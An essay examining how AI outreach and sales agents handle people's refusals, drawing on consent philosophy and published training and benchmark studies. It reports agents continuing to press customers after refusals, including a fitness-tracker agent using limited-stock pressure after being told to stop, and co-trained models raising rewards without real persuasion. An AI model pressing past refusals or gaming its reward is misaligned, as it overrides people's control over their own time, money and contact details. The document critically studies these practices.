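# Should AI agents treat a human refusal as an obstacle to optimise around?

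## What a refusal is and how repeated asking weakens it

An outreach agent is an AI system that contacts people by phone, email or text on someone else's behalf to get them to agree to something, such as a purchase, a donation, a job application or a short survey. Sales teams call the desired outcome a *conversion*. Many people will say no, and what the agent does next depends largely on what its developers rewarded during training.

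Suppose a gym's AI agent phones a man who once filled in a form on the gym's website and offers him a membership at $40 a month. He answers, "No. It's too expensive, and I'm in the middle of dinner." The agent could end the call and take his number off its list. It could offer him a cheaper off-peak plan, or apologise and ring again the next day at four. Or it could end the call politely, and the developer could then add the recording to thousands of others and train the agent to get fewer refusals.

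His "no" is a refusal, meaning a person's expressed decision not to do, buy, continue or be contacted about something. It is a hard refusal, like "stop calling me", because he says it outright. "I'll think about it" would have been a soft refusal, an indirect or deferred no that people often say to be polite but sometimes mean literally. "It's too expensive" is an objection, a stated reason for hesitating that sales practice treats as something to answer. The dinner has nothing to do with the gym, and a keen sales manager would treat it as permission to call back later.

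He has not specified the scope of his refusal, meaning which requests, senders, channels and period of time it covers. He may have turned down this plan or every plan, this call or all calls, the gym alone or also the chain that owns it. A refusal is final if it ends further asking within its scope until the person reopens the matter. A refusal with a narrow scope can still be final. For example, "not this month" can rule out further asking until the month ends.

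### What a no does

Philosophers often treat consent as a *normative power*, an ability to change what people owe one another. *Normative Powers (revised)* (Raz, 2019) explains such powers by the values that justify people having them. Taking $40 from the man's account without his agreement would wrong him, so the gym has a duty not to do it. If he refuses to buy, that duty, which his consent would have removed, stays as it was.

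In *The possibility of consent*, Owens (2011) argues that people have reason to want this power because they have a "permissive interest", an interest in certain acts wronging them unless they declare otherwise. This is separate from any interest in how things turn out. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, explains that an act can therefore wrong someone without setting back any human interest, which Owens calls "bare wronging". If the gym enrolled the man without asking, and he got fit and was delighted, he would still have a complaint. This matters for outreach because people often defend pressing on by saying that the customer ends up glad.

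The reviewer suspects that ordinary social practices could explain bare wronging without any special class of interests. Murphy (2025) credits Raz with first developing the normative-power account of promises, but rejects it for a view in the tradition of David Hume, on which such obligations rest on convention. The dispute matters less in the gym case, because on either view the duty exists and the man's word controls it. But the conventional view adds a worry. If the force of a refusal depends on people generally honouring it, many callers who treat refusals as the start of a negotiation could weaken the convention.

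Refusing a thing is different from refusing to be asked for it. Caponetto (2023), in *The Pragmatic Structure of Refusal*, analyses a refusal as a reply that stops a conditional obligation from becoming a real one. The gym's offer obliges it to let the man in if he accepts, and accepting would oblige him to pay. His no cancels both conditional obligations. But this analysis still allows the gym to make a new offer a minute later, with new conditional obligations that take another no to cancel.

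"Stop calling me" works differently, because it does change what the gym owes him. Assuming the gym was allowed to call him before he said it, it no longer is. A refusal is final only if it is aimed at the asking itself, as this one is, or if by convention a plain no to the offer also rules out asking again. Much of the disagreement about how outreach agents should behave is about whether a plain no does rule out asking again.

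### A no that the hearer does not take as one

Refusing is an act people perform by speaking, and such acts can fail. Hornsby (2003), in *Free Speech and Hate Speech*, gives the example of a woman warning a man about a bull. She has warned him only if he recognises that she is warning him, which is called *uptake*. Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, adds that the rules that empower people to do things with words also determine when an attempt has no effect. Until 1991, English law held that a wife could not refuse her husband sex. She was allowed to say no, but her words had no legal force as a refusal.

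Both philosophers developed these ideas mainly for sexual refusal and free speech. A sales call is a far smaller matter, but the same structure applies. McGowan (2009), in *On Silencing and Sexual Refusal*, distinguishes a hearer who does not recognise that the speaker means to refuse from one who recognises it but believes that the speaker has no authority to refuse. She separates both from a hearer who understands the refusal and ignores it. Her point about authority also applies outside sex, as when an employer wrongly assumes that an employee cannot refuse overtime.

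All of this can happen on the gym's calls. The agent's software may label "I'm all right, thanks" as a neutral remark. The gym's manager may believe that the man gave up his right to refuse calls by filling in the web form. Or the agent may log the refusal correctly and ring again anyway.

It is hard to say whether the man consented to calls by sending the web form. According to an unsigned commentary, *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, Raz defined consent as behaviour a person undertakes believing that it will change someone else's normative situation. The person may have a different purpose. A walker who enters a park past a notice of its rules can consent to them while only wanting a walk. By that test, the man consented to calls if he believed that sending the form would permit them, even if he only wanted the price list. If the permission was in a paragraph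 he never opened, he probably did not consent. People can also withdraw an acceptance, as Caponetto notes of someone who joins a New Year's singing circle and then pulls back his hands.

If uptake decides everything, the gym could make refusal impossible by installing an agent that never recognises one. A company should not be able to reduce its duties that way. Harrison and Tanter (2024), in *Whose Uptake Matters*, raise a similar worry about theories on which the hearer's uptake largely determines what the speaker did. Alexander Bird had argued earlier that refusing does not need uptake at all, and Mikkola (2011), in *Illocution, silencing and the act of refusal*, defended Langton and Hornsby against him. McGowan's solution seems the best, and it is to separate refusing from communicating a refusal. A police officer who signals to a motorist to pull over has arguably obliged him to do so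 even if the motorist misreads the signal. Similarly, the man on the phone has refused, however the software labelled his words, and the missing uptake is a fault in the gym's system.

### Ignoring a no, answering it, and learning from it

An agent ignores a refusal when it carries on as if the person had not spoken, or calls the next day with the same offer. This is the easiest case to judge and to catch, since the refusal and the next call both leave a record.

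Answering the reason behind a no is more respectable. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, uses "persuasion" to mean offering reasons in order to change someone's mind, and an agent does this when it answers "too expensive" with an honest account of the off-peak plan. But Stevens and Casey, in *Asking before Arguing*, ask whether one ought to get someone's consent before arguing with them, because a reason, once understood, affects a person's beliefs in ways he does not directly control. On a sales call, the man has just said that he wants no more of the conversation. He may also have mentioned the price only to be polite, without wanting a rebuttal. One honest answer to an objection seems defensible after a soft refusal, but it is much more difficult to justify after a hard one. A caller who treats every reason as an opening to argue also gives people grounds to stop explaining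 their refusals.

An agent can learn from many refusals without pressing anyone who has refused. Over a hundred thousand calls, training makes it use the wordings that preceded a yes more often, which affects people it has not yet phoned. Some of what it learns may be harmless, such as not ringing at dinner time. But on Caponetto's account, a refusal is a reply to an offer or request that leaves room for refusal, and training can favour wordings that leave less room. "Would you like to join?" invites a no. "Does Tuesday or Thursday suit you for your first session?" makes a no awkward, and a person who hears "I've reserved your place from Monday" may not notice that there was a question.

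A person can still refuse before being asked. Caponetto describes an intern whose boss asks him to fetch coffee every morning, until one day he says "No" before she speaks. He is refusing a request that their routine already implies. Refusing this way takes more nerve than answering a question, and fewer people will do it. An agent trained in this way could record fewer and fewer refusals without ever overriding one, and a developer who counted only ignored refusals would see nothing wrong.

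### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose each request has a chance *p* of getting a yes, independent of earlier requests. The chance of at least one yes in *n* requests is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 3%, a person asked once will almost always refuse, but the chance of at least one yes in twenty requests is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%.

With 10,000 such people, one call to each gives the gym 300 members and 9,700 refusals. If the agent calls each person up to twenty times and stops only at a yes, the gym gets about 4,560 members and 147,500 refusals from roughly 152,000 calls. At $40 for the first month, each call brings in $1.20 on average (3% of $40). The wages of human callers would have ended this early, but if an automated call costs a few cents, every call is profitable on average. Under independence, the chance of a yes never falls, so the twentieth call is worth as much as the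 first and no number of refusals gives the gym a financial reason to stop.

What weakens the refusal is a lopsided stopping rule. A yes ends the sequence and a no only ends the round.

Unlike coin flips, a person's earlier refusals can affect their next answer. Some people tire and become more likely to give in each time they are asked, while others become more firmly opposed. A 3% average may also combine a minority who are open to the idea with a majority who will never join. The figures below are invented, and in every row the first call succeeds 3% of the time.

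| How people respond to being asked again | Yes within 1 ask | Within 5 | Within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 3% chance every time | 3% | 14% | 46% |
| They tire: the chance rises one percentage point after each no | 3% | 23% | 93% |
| They harden: the chance halves after each no | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| One person in ten has a 30% chance each time, the rest have none | 3% | 8% | 10% |

The gym cannot tell from first calls which row it is in. It can find out only by calling people who have already refused, and whether it should do that is the question in dispute. In the last row, most of the gain comes early, and after five refusals the next call has about a 0.5% chance of working, so even a purely commercial caller might stop there. The second row is troubling because it is the best for sales, so an agent rewarded for conversions would learn to seek out people who behave that way.

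A sales record looks the same whether the man changed his mind or gave up. The law and ordinary morality already give less weight to agreements obtained by duress or deception, but twenty phone calls are not clearly either. Still, if the power to refuse is meant to give him control over what others may do to him, a process that starts again after every no and stops at the first yes leaves him with little of it.

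### Whose no it is

The person an agent works for can say no to it, just as the outsiders it contacts can. If the gym's owner tells the agent not to offer discounts, she is exercising her authority over the gym's business, and developers have strong commercial reasons to make agents follow such instructions. The man on the phone has no authority over the agent's work, but he does have authority over his own money and at least some over who may ring him at home. An agent could therefore be very obedient to the gym's owner while treating every outsider's refusal as information about the market.

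The owner cannot give permission on his behalf either. Caponetto imagines Matt asking Clare whether he may borrow a laptop that belongs to Anna. Clare's yes does not give him permission, because the laptop is not hers to lend. If the agent asks the owner "May I ring the people who refused?" and she agrees, it has her permission to spend the gym's money on the calls, but it still lacks permission from the people who refused.

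### Information, cost or limit

An agent can treat a refusal as information about what the man will do. It then updates its estimate and picks the next step most likely to lead to a sale, whether that is offering him the off-peak plan, calling him at four or calling someone else. It may well leave him alone, but only because he now seems unlikely to buy. Agents trained on sales conversations and rewarded only for conversions would behave this way by default.

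A developer can also treat a refusal as a *penalty*, subtracting something from the agent's reward each time it asks again after a no. Suppose the penalty is equivalent to $5. If asking again has a 3% chance of making a $40 sale, its expected value is $1.20, so the agent stops. If the sale is a $400 annual contract at the same odds, the expected value is $12, so the agent asks again. The agent therefore keeps asking whenever it expects to gain enough, which is sensible if asking again is only a nuisance but odd if the agent has a duty to stop.

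A refusal can also be treated as a *limit*, meaning that the agent may not ask again, whatever the expected gain. The limit applies only to what the system recognises as a refusal, so the developer has a motive to make it recognise few. A broad definition of refusal would also cut off people who said "I'll think about it" and meant it, and defenders of survey follow-ups and health reminders can reasonably argue that a second request sometimes benefits people. The question for an outreach agent is which of these ways to treat a refusal, and whether to treat "I'll think about it" the same as "stop calling me".

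## Sales agents trained and tested on customers who say no

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has trained a sales agent much like the gym's. It phones people who have browsed or enquired about cars on the platform Dcar and asks to add them on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, where it can send quotes, videos and inspection reports. A call counts as a conversion if the customer agrees to be added, and the agent does not try to sell a car during the call. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the training in enough detail to trace how a customer's refusal changes the agent.

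### How a refusal becomes a number

The 9-billion-parameter language model, small by current standards, first learned to imitate human salespeople by predicting what they said next in about 50,000 transcripts of real calls. At this stage, a customer's refusal served only as context for predicting the salesperson's reply. If the salespeople usually answered "I'm not interested" with another offer, the model learned to do the same.

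Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training makes it do more of whatever earns a higher *reward*. The agent practised on a *simulated customer*, a second language model that played the buyer. Its 3,000 invented profiles specified such things as budget, family situation and how much the person wanted a car. A third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the calls, and the reward combined two scores:

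reward = 0.2 × turn score + 0.8 × outcome score

The turn score depends on what the agent said during the call, with later turns counting for less, and the outcome score depends on how the call ended.

The training method compares four calls to the same customer. In an invented example, one call ends in a yes (outcome score 1), three end in a refusal (outcome score 0), and every call gets a turn score of 0.5. The successful call gets a reward of 0.9 and the others get 0.1 each, for an average of 0.3. The method subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.35, which gives +1.73 for the successful call and −0.58 for each of the others. Everything the agent said in the successful call then becomes more likely, and everything it said in the other three becomes less likely. If the agent ended one of those three with a polite goodbye as soon as the customer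 refused, training discourages that goodbye too.

Good conduct can offset only a little of this. On the same assumptions, a refusal with a perfect turn score earns 0.2, and a yes with the worst possible turn score earns 0.8.

The turn score matters much more when the customer refuses all four times. The outcome scores are then equal and cancel out, and the method rescales the remaining differences, so the agent learns only from the turn scores. If the judge deducted points for pressing people who had refused, the effect would therefore be strongest with customers who were never going to agree.

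Wang and colleagues do not print the marking scheme that the judge used in training, so it is unclear whether the judge took such marks off. They do print a version of the agent's prompt, which forbids pressuring a customer who has clearly refused and requires a polite ending once further *retention attempts* (offers or arguments made after a refusal) are inappropriate. But if calls that break these instructions get more yeses and lose no marks, training will teach the agent to break them. The only penalty that the agent certainly faced was indirect, since an annoyed customer could hang up instead of agreeing.

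### A customer made of three scores

Wang and colleagues tested the finished agent on a different simulated customer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 played 500 new people and kept three scores between 0 and 1 for each. *Willingness* is how worthwhile the person finds learning more about the car, *trust* is how much they believe the agent, and *patience* is how ready they are to keep listening. After each of the agent's turns, GPT-5.5 adjusted the scores according to a fixed list of 18 behaviours, some of which appear here.

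| What the agent does | Willingness | Trust | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the main question directly | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gives evidence or concrete details | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Pushes lightly after answering | +0.02 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Respects privacy or offers to disturb less | 0 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Keeps pitching to someone who is busy | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Talks at length, as if from a script | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
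| Keeps asking for the contact after an explicit refusal | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

For example, a customer with average starting scores has about 0.41 for willingness, 0.52 for trust and 0.54 for patience. If he declines to be added on WeChat and the agent asks again, his scores fall to 0.29, 0.42 and 0.42. If the agent's next turn answers his question about the warranty directly and with supporting details, his scores rise by 0.13, 0.12 and 0.03, to 0.42, 0.54 and 0.45. He is now slightly more willing and trusting than before the agent ignored his refusal, but less patient.

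The scores guide GPT-5.5's replies but don't fully determine them. It can hang up at any point, and its prompt forbids it to arbitrarily change an explicit refusal later in the call. Still, the scoring system treats a refusal as a penalty that the agent can make up for. The penalty is also moderate, since a long scripted speech reduces patience more.

This list played no part in training. The simulated customer used in training kept only willingness and patience, and could respond with a soft refusal, a hard refusal or hanging up. It was also learning, with a reward for realistic behaviour, and became harder to persuade over time. Wang and colleagues trained the two models together because an agent that always faces the same customer learns that customer's quirks. When they gave both models a shared reward instead, seller and buyer settled into patterns that raised the reward without real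 persuasion, and only 38.0% of the test customers agreed even once. Giving the customer model its own reward avoids this, but its growing resistance also gives the agent more refusals to practise on, and the agent's reward still favours getting past them.

### What counted as a yes

The agent called each of the 500 test customers three times, with no memory of earlier calls. It found that 89.6% of customers agreed to the WeChat contact in at least one call, compared with 84.6% for the best agent trained against a fixed customer. The average success rate of a single call is a more natural measure of what a phone call achieves. It can be calculated by adding the numbers of customers who agreed at least once, at least twice and all three times, then dividing by the 1,500 calls.

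| Agent (9 billion parameters) | Yes in at least 1 of 3 calls | At least 2 | All 3 | Average per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of transcripts only | 62.8% | 22.2% | 4.8% | 29.9% |
| Best agent trained against a fixed customer | 84.6% | 54.4% | 19.6% | 52.9% |
| Agent trained against a learning customer | 89.6% | 63.2% | 23.8% | 58.9% |

Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the number of yeses per call compared with training the agent to copy human salespeople. The agent's rate of unsupported claims also rose, from 2.5% to 8.5%.

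Of the 500 customers, 133 had opted in by accident. Only 52 customers never agreed in any call, so at least 81 of the accidental ones agreed at least once. If consenting to calls requires believing that you are giving permission for them, the customers who opted in by accident had not consented even to the first call. Some real people in their position might be glad of the help. Others would be giving a car dealer their private contact details because a well-trained caller made it easy.

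During the test, the prompt allowed the agent at most one light retention attempt after an explicit refusal. The attempt had to offer something new, and if it failed, the agent had to end the call. This rule is restrained by telesales standards, but it lets the agent give a customer who says "don't add me" one more reason to be added before the refusal takes effect.

It is hard to tell how well the agent kept to this rule. GPT-5.5 logged which of the 18 behaviours occurred on each turn, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often the agent kept asking after an explicit refusal. Their check for deception after each call covers false statements about the car and deliberately excludes repeated pushes. Customers' patience with the agent rose by 0.259 on average, compared with 0.120 for the best agent trained against a fixed customer. This is some indirect evidence that the agent did not badger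 most customers, though it could still have badgered a minority.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the recorded yeses were real. Two trained annotators read 200 conversations without knowing which agent had made the call or what the simulator had recorded. Of the 91 calls recorded as a yes, both annotators found consent in 80, neither found it in 2, and they disagreed about 9.

This audit guards against an agent that learns to have a yes recorded when the customer never gave one. It tests only whether the customer's words supported the record, so a yes after three refusals would pass as easily as an immediate one. The customers were also language models, so no person had consented to anything.

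### Asking people who have already declined

Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sell More, Play Less*, built a test called SalesLLM that sends agents back to people who said no. The main part covers 1,805 sales conversations about financial services and consumer goods. Half of an agent's score depends on how likely the customer seems to buy when the conversation ends. The other half is a language model's rating of the selling, which includes "objection resolution". An agent gets credit for resolving an objection only if it offers specific evidence and the customer's later replies show that the worry has eased.

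That is a sensible way to stop agents from earning marks with empty talk, but it gives no credit for letting an objection stand. An agent that hears a polite no, thanks the customer and stops gets 6 out of 10 for the customer's intention. The other half of its score, for selling, can be only 2 or 3 without substantial progress, so its overall score is a little over 4. Persuading the same customer to show "potential interest" would raise the intention score to 8 and probably raise the selling score as well.

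In the re-approach test, Su and colleagues took conversations that had ended with the customer uninterested in buying and gave three leading models up to two more attempts. The models could see the earlier conversation. Scores ranged from 4.4 for ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro in English to 6.20 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in Chinese. The same models had scored between about 5.5 and 7.0 across all customers, but those averages include customers who were keen from the start, so the difference does not measure the effect of asking again.

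In English, Doubao's second approach lowered its average score by 0.34 compared with the first conversation. Su and colleagues give the example of a customer who is offered a fitness tracker and ends the first conversation by promising to think about it. The agent returns with a 20% discount for this week only, and the customer replies that they have not changed their mind. When the agent mentions other hesitant buyers who ended up happy, the customer calls this pushy. The agent promises not to apply any pressure, then adds that stock is limited and the price may rise. The customer writes, "Please stop messaging me about this."

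In this conversation, the customer went from a soft refusal to a hard one within three messages, and the score fell from 4.74 to 3.80. The label for the customer's intention dropped from 6 points to 4, and because that label has a weight of one half, its drop accounts for the whole fall in the score. The rating of the agent's selling can therefore hardly have fallen, although the agent had just driven the customer away.

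Su and colleagues detected the damage only because they had trained their own simulated customer on more than 8,000 sales conversations involving human crowdworkers. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the customer, it responded politely to this sort of pressure. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) gives direct evidence of the problem by comparing real and simulated buyers at 595 points in sales conversations. After a pitch, real buyers considered the offer 45.3% of the time and simulated ones 75.2%. After a push to close the sale, real buyers resisted 18.9% of the time and simulated ones 10.7%, a difference that is only just statistically significant.

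An agent trained on such customers would learn that pressure works better than it does. A company has a commercial reason to correct this, because the agent would lose sales. But training on more accurate simulated customers would not necessarily make the agent gentler, because the agent would also learn which kinds of pressure real people give in to.

### Longer calls

A caller can also press a customer by keeping the conversation going. *SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated sales of Samsung phones in India, running 3,600 conversations at each of three limits: 5, 10 and 20 turns. The simulated buyers bought in 16.1% of conversations with the 5-turn limit, 44.4% with the 10-turn limit and 42.6% with the 20-turn limit.

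The experiment is weak evidence about what a fifteenth turn does to someone who has been refusing since the third. Raising the limit above ten turns didn't help, but few conversations seem to have gone on much longer than that. With Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models tested, conversations averaged 8.4 turns under the limit of ten and 8.3 under the limit of twenty. The figure for five turns was low because the sales agents worked through a sequence from finding out what the buyer needs to making a final offer, and five turns often cut it short.

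Teja and colleagues also tested a more forceful way to retain buyers. If the buyer's interest was still low at the fifth turn, a simulated store manager took over, with authority to cut the price by 5,000 rupees. Average conversion fell by 0.8 percentage points.

All four models were small, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, but they produced very different buyers. At ten turns, conversion was 24.2% with Llama and 72.6% with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Teja and colleagues attribute Phi's higher rate to weak resistance. One buyer, Rahul, was agreeing to phones he could not afford, unless a trade-in covered the difference. He has a firm ceiling of 15,000 rupees, but the cheapest phone costs 17,999, and four of the five sales agents can take off at most 2,500. The five lowest conversion rates, from 16.8% to 21.7%, all belong to a different buyer, so Rahul must have bought at least about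 that often.

Unlike the other tests, SmartSalesBench gives each buyer a list of "hard no" phrases and ends the conversation when the buyer uses one. This makes a hard refusal a limit that the agent can't get past by offering a discount. But the rule only works for phrases on the list, and real people refuse in ways that nobody has listed.

### Telling a refusal from a weak lead

Su and colleagues trained a small language model to sort conversations by the customer's intention, using 19,178 real marketing conversations labelled by human experts. It chose the right label 93.5% of the time in Chinese and 92.9% in English. GPT-4o was right 69.6% and 68.9% of the time with instructions alone, and 78.4% and 81.9% with ten worked examples added. Newer general models may well do better, and Su and colleagues do not claim that the remaining gap is inherent to GPT-4o.

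These figures suggest that a company could recognise most refusals cheaply. But the model sorts people by how likely they are to buy, using five labels: clear purchase intent, potential interest, no intention, perfunctory and insulting. "No intention" covers both explicit and implicit refusals. In the fitness tracker example, "I'll think about it" received that label, while "please stop messaging me" received "perfunctory", the label for curt and disengaged replies. There is no label for requests to end contact. If such requests were rare in the test data, a model could score 93% and miss every one of them. Other developers have trained separate models to decide when to end a call.

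Salesforce, one of the largest makers of sales software, offers an agent that emails potential customers. Its *Agentforce for Sales Development Implementation Guide* describes separate branches for people who don't reply, those who reply with a question or a meeting request, and those who ask to opt out. The business using the software chooses how many times the agent nudges people and how long it waits in between. The software handles opt-outs through a field on the person's record, which can work as a limit because a program can check it before every email, regardless of how promising the customer looks.

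Salesforce also advertises that the agent can "handle objections" using company material such as case studies. A reply like "thanks, but we're happy with our current supplier" declines the offer without asking to opt out, so it is unclear which function should handle it. A business keen on meetings would be tempted to treat it as an objection. ServiceNow's *Help nurture new leads agentic workflow* describes a "Lead Disinterest" agent that suits such replies better, because it handles disqualifying people as well as opt-outs.

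### Live calls to hotels

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, report a test in which Fliggy, the travel platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, used an AI agent to phone hotel managers and ask them to lower their room prices. In a comparison covering 9,653 live conversations, managers responded to the agent's opening in 58.86% of calls, up from 46.72% with the older system. They agreed to 25.26% of the requested price changes, up from 19.32%. Zeng and colleagues describe a success rate of about 25% as comparable to that of human staff. The older system worked by recognising the manager's intent, so much of the gain probably came from more natural conversation, and persistence alone cannot explain it.

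This agent's reward is unusually explicit about refusals. A model trained on people's preferences between pairs of replies supplied the main reward. A second language model then deducted points using a written list of rules, with each point changing the main reward by 1%. The agent loses 5 points if the hotel manager is upset and it keeps talking about the price without soothing them, and also loses 5 if the manager is calm and it doesn't press for a lower price. This teaches people that politeness does not work, because a manager who declines calmly gives the agent a reason to continue, while one who gets angry at least gives it a reason to change its tone.

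Under the same list, an agent also loses 30 points if it treats a manager's silence as agreement, which would cut a reward of 1 to 0.7. The prompt limits the agent to two attempts at persuasion when the manager's price stays above what Fliggy will accept.

The examples of preferred replies show what the agent learned to do within those limits. In one, a manager says that the proposed price is too low to leave any profit. The rejected reply bluntly names a slightly higher price, while the preferred reply reassures the manager, tells them not to joke and names the same price. Both replies ask again, so the agent can only learn from the comparison how to ask better. Zeng and colleagues later present another exchange as progress. A manager says "then don't change it for me", and the trained agent answers with sympathy, a longer argument and another request.

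Haggling is normal between businesses, and a hotel manager who says a price is too low may well expect a counter-offer. The managers also have a continuing relationship with Fliggy and some experience of such calls. The same reward would be much harder to defend if the agent were calling someone at home who had once filled in a web form.

### Other rewards, and what the scores leave out

Other published rewards also lack a term for honouring a refusal. *PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) trained an insurance agent on five measures, which include fitting the customer's intent and being persuasive. One discourages repetition, but it compares the wording of consecutive replies, so an agent could repeat a request without penalty by rephrasing it. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) rewarded a model for shifting the opinion of a simulated opponent that always started out disagreeing. The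 model learned to predict objections before the opponent raised them. On a sales call, this would help an agent head off a refusal before the customer could express it, though it may be fair in a debate, where the other side has agreed to argue.

Almost all of these measurements stop when the conversation does. In the ByteDance test, the agent succeeds if the simulated customer confirms the WeChat contact, and the simulation then ends. A real person might block the contact that evening, or regret a purchase for months. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026), which describes a donation agent from the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, comes closest to measuring regret. It penalises the agent when people change their minds, for example by promising a donation and then not giving. With the penalty, fewer people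 took back their agreement. But withdrawing a promise is also a way of refusing, and the penalty trains the agent to prevent it.

Complaint counts are also missing, even for the live test. Fliggy could presumably have counted the managers who complained or asked not to be called again, but Zeng, Chen and their co-workers report only responses and agreed prices. The new agent could have improved both figures by winning more price cuts while also annoying more of the managers who refused.

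People who just want to be left alone hardly appear. Each of the twelve buyers in SmartSalesBench comes with a fear and a particular argument that starts to overcome it. The environmentally minded buyer warms to a recycling programme, and the buyer worried about money to monthly payments within budget. Under this design, every refusal has a concern behind it that the right reply could address, but some people only want the call to end. If one of the ByteDance customers who opted in by accident says no and the agent politely says goodbye, the call counts as a failure in the test.

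## An AI that decides when a sales call should end

Giving up on a customer can be good for sales because it frees the salesperson to ring someone else. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) trained a language model to decide when to give up. Their "stopping agent" follows the transcript of a call between a human salesperson and a customer, and at set moments it either ends the call or does nothing, without ever speaking to the customer. It ends calls because the salesperson's time is scarce, rather than out of respect for a refusal, so an AI caller, whose time is much less scarce, would have less reason to stop.

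### The stopping rule

Mathematicians call this sort of decision an *optimal stopping* problem. Someone waiting for a late bus faces one: the bus may come in the next minute, but they could also spend that minute walking. The rule is to quit when

value of quitting now > value of waiting one more period + expected value of what follows

Quitting a sales call before a sale is worth zero. Waiting has a negative value because it uses up the salesperson's time, so staying on the call is worth the chance of a sale minus the value of the extra time. The salesperson should therefore quit once the chance of a sale is no longer worth that time.

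Manzoor and colleagues value time on a call by what the salesperson could have sold to somebody else. The average call in their data lasted 195 seconds and 5.5% of calls ended in a sale, so a minute is worth about 1.7% of a sale. The calculation gives no value to the customer's time, and the customer's refusal matters only if it changes the chance of a sale.

### Learning from calls that are already over

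During a call, nobody knows whether it will end in a sale. Afterwards it is easy to work out when the salesperson should have quit. Ascarza (2026), in *Agentic AI for Frontline Decision-Making*, gives a small example with two chances to quit, where a second costs *c* and a sale is worth *b*:

- Quitting at 60 seconds is worth −60*c*.
- Quitting at 90 seconds is worth −90*c*.
- Staying on for another *L* seconds until the customer buys is worth *b* − (*L* + 90)*c*.

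The best decision is the one with the highest value. Suppose a sale is worth 1. If the customer buys and the call takes 630 seconds, the average for successful calls, staying on is worth about 0.82 and quitting at 60 seconds is worth about −0.02. If the customer never buys, staying on only lowers the value, so the best decision is to quit at 60 seconds.

This works because the agent can only wait or quit. If it waits, the call continues exactly as in the recording, so the researchers don't have to guess what the customer would have said.

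With the study's figures, the correct labels depend only on whether the customer bought. Every failed call is labelled "quit" from the first opportunity onwards. A successful call is labelled "wait" throughout unless it took about an hour, and none did, since the longest took 52 minutes. If a customer said "I'm not interested" in the first minute and signed up in the tenth, the label just after the refusal is "wait".

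Manzoor and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, to produce these labels from the transcript up to each moment. OpenAI helped fund the study. The model gives a probability that quitting is right, and the agent quits if that probability is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold for each decision on a separate batch of calls, working backwards from the last decision, to get the highest average reward. The cost of each minute matters most at this step, since a higher cost justifies quitting on weaker evidence.

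### More sales from shorter calls

The data covered 11,627 calls that 79 salespeople made in one month for a large European telecoms firm. They rang the firm's mobile customers and offered to switch their electricity supplier. Failed calls took up 82% of the time. Manzoor and colleagues tested the agent on 2,438 calls they had kept out of training.

| | Time on calls | Sales kept | Extra sales expected from the time saved | Total |
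|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salespeople alone | 128 hours | 132 | none | 132 |
| Agent can quit at 60 or 90 seconds | 82 hours | 128 | 47 | 175 |
| Agent can also quit at 30 seconds | 59 hours | 110 | 71 | 181 |

The cautious version cut call time by 36% and raised expected sales by 33%. It kept 130 of the 132 sales according to the paper's introduction, but the results section lists four lost sales, which leaves 128. The aggressive version cut call time by 54% and raised expected sales by 37%. According to the abstract, it preserved "nearly all sales", but it lost 22, or one in six.

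These results come from replaying recordings, and no salesperson used the agent on a live call. The figures for lost sales and saved time are therefore reliable for these calls, but the extra sales are an estimate that assumes the firm has plenty of other people to call who are just as likely to buy. Manzoor and colleagues also tried the aggressive version, without retraining, on a campaign six months later. It lost 130 of 405 sales, but saved so many hours that expected sales still rose by 16%.

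A shorter call benefits a customer who doesn't want to switch, and the agent can't keep anyone on the phone longer than the salesperson would have. But the firm gains only by using the spare time to ring other people. At the average call length, the 69 hours saved would allow about 1,270 more calls, of which about 1,200 would fail. Each person loses less time, but about 50% more people get a call. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Power of AI Stopping Agents* accurately describes the agent as protecting the salesperson's time.

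### "No me interesa"

Manzoor and colleagues looked for the words in the Spanish-language calls that best predicted when a salesperson would quit a call. By far the strongest predictor was "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"). But customers said this in the first minute of only 7.4% of the failed test calls, so a salesperson who waits to hear it before quitting will often wait a long time.

Manzoor and colleagues conclude that salespeople give the phrase too much weight. Its words correlated at 0.17 to 0.24 with salespeople quitting a call, but at only 0.03 to 0.06 with the risk of failure predicted by GPT-4.1. They suggest that the phrase stands out because sales training presents it as the classic objection.

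Another explanation is that the salespeople stopped because the customer had refused. Someone who thinks it rude to carry on after "I'm not interested" will stop there, whether or not those words predict a failed sale. This politeness looks like a forecasting error if only sales and time are measured. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be partly true.

The low correlation with failure also doesn't show that people who say "no me interesa" are easy to win over. The phrase is rare early in calls and about 95% of calls fail anyway, so the correlation would be low even if nobody who said it went on to buy. Manzoor and colleagues don't report how many people said it and then bought, which would show how many sales a firm would lose by ending the call there.

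The agent relied on a wider range of words, which changed during the call. At 30 seconds, it tended to quit after "dígame" ("tell me") or "quién" ("who") and to wait after "soy yo" ("it's me"). At 60 seconds, the words linked to quitting included "no" and "interesa". At 90 seconds, they included "no" and "tengo" ("I have"), perhaps because people were explaining that they already had a supplier.

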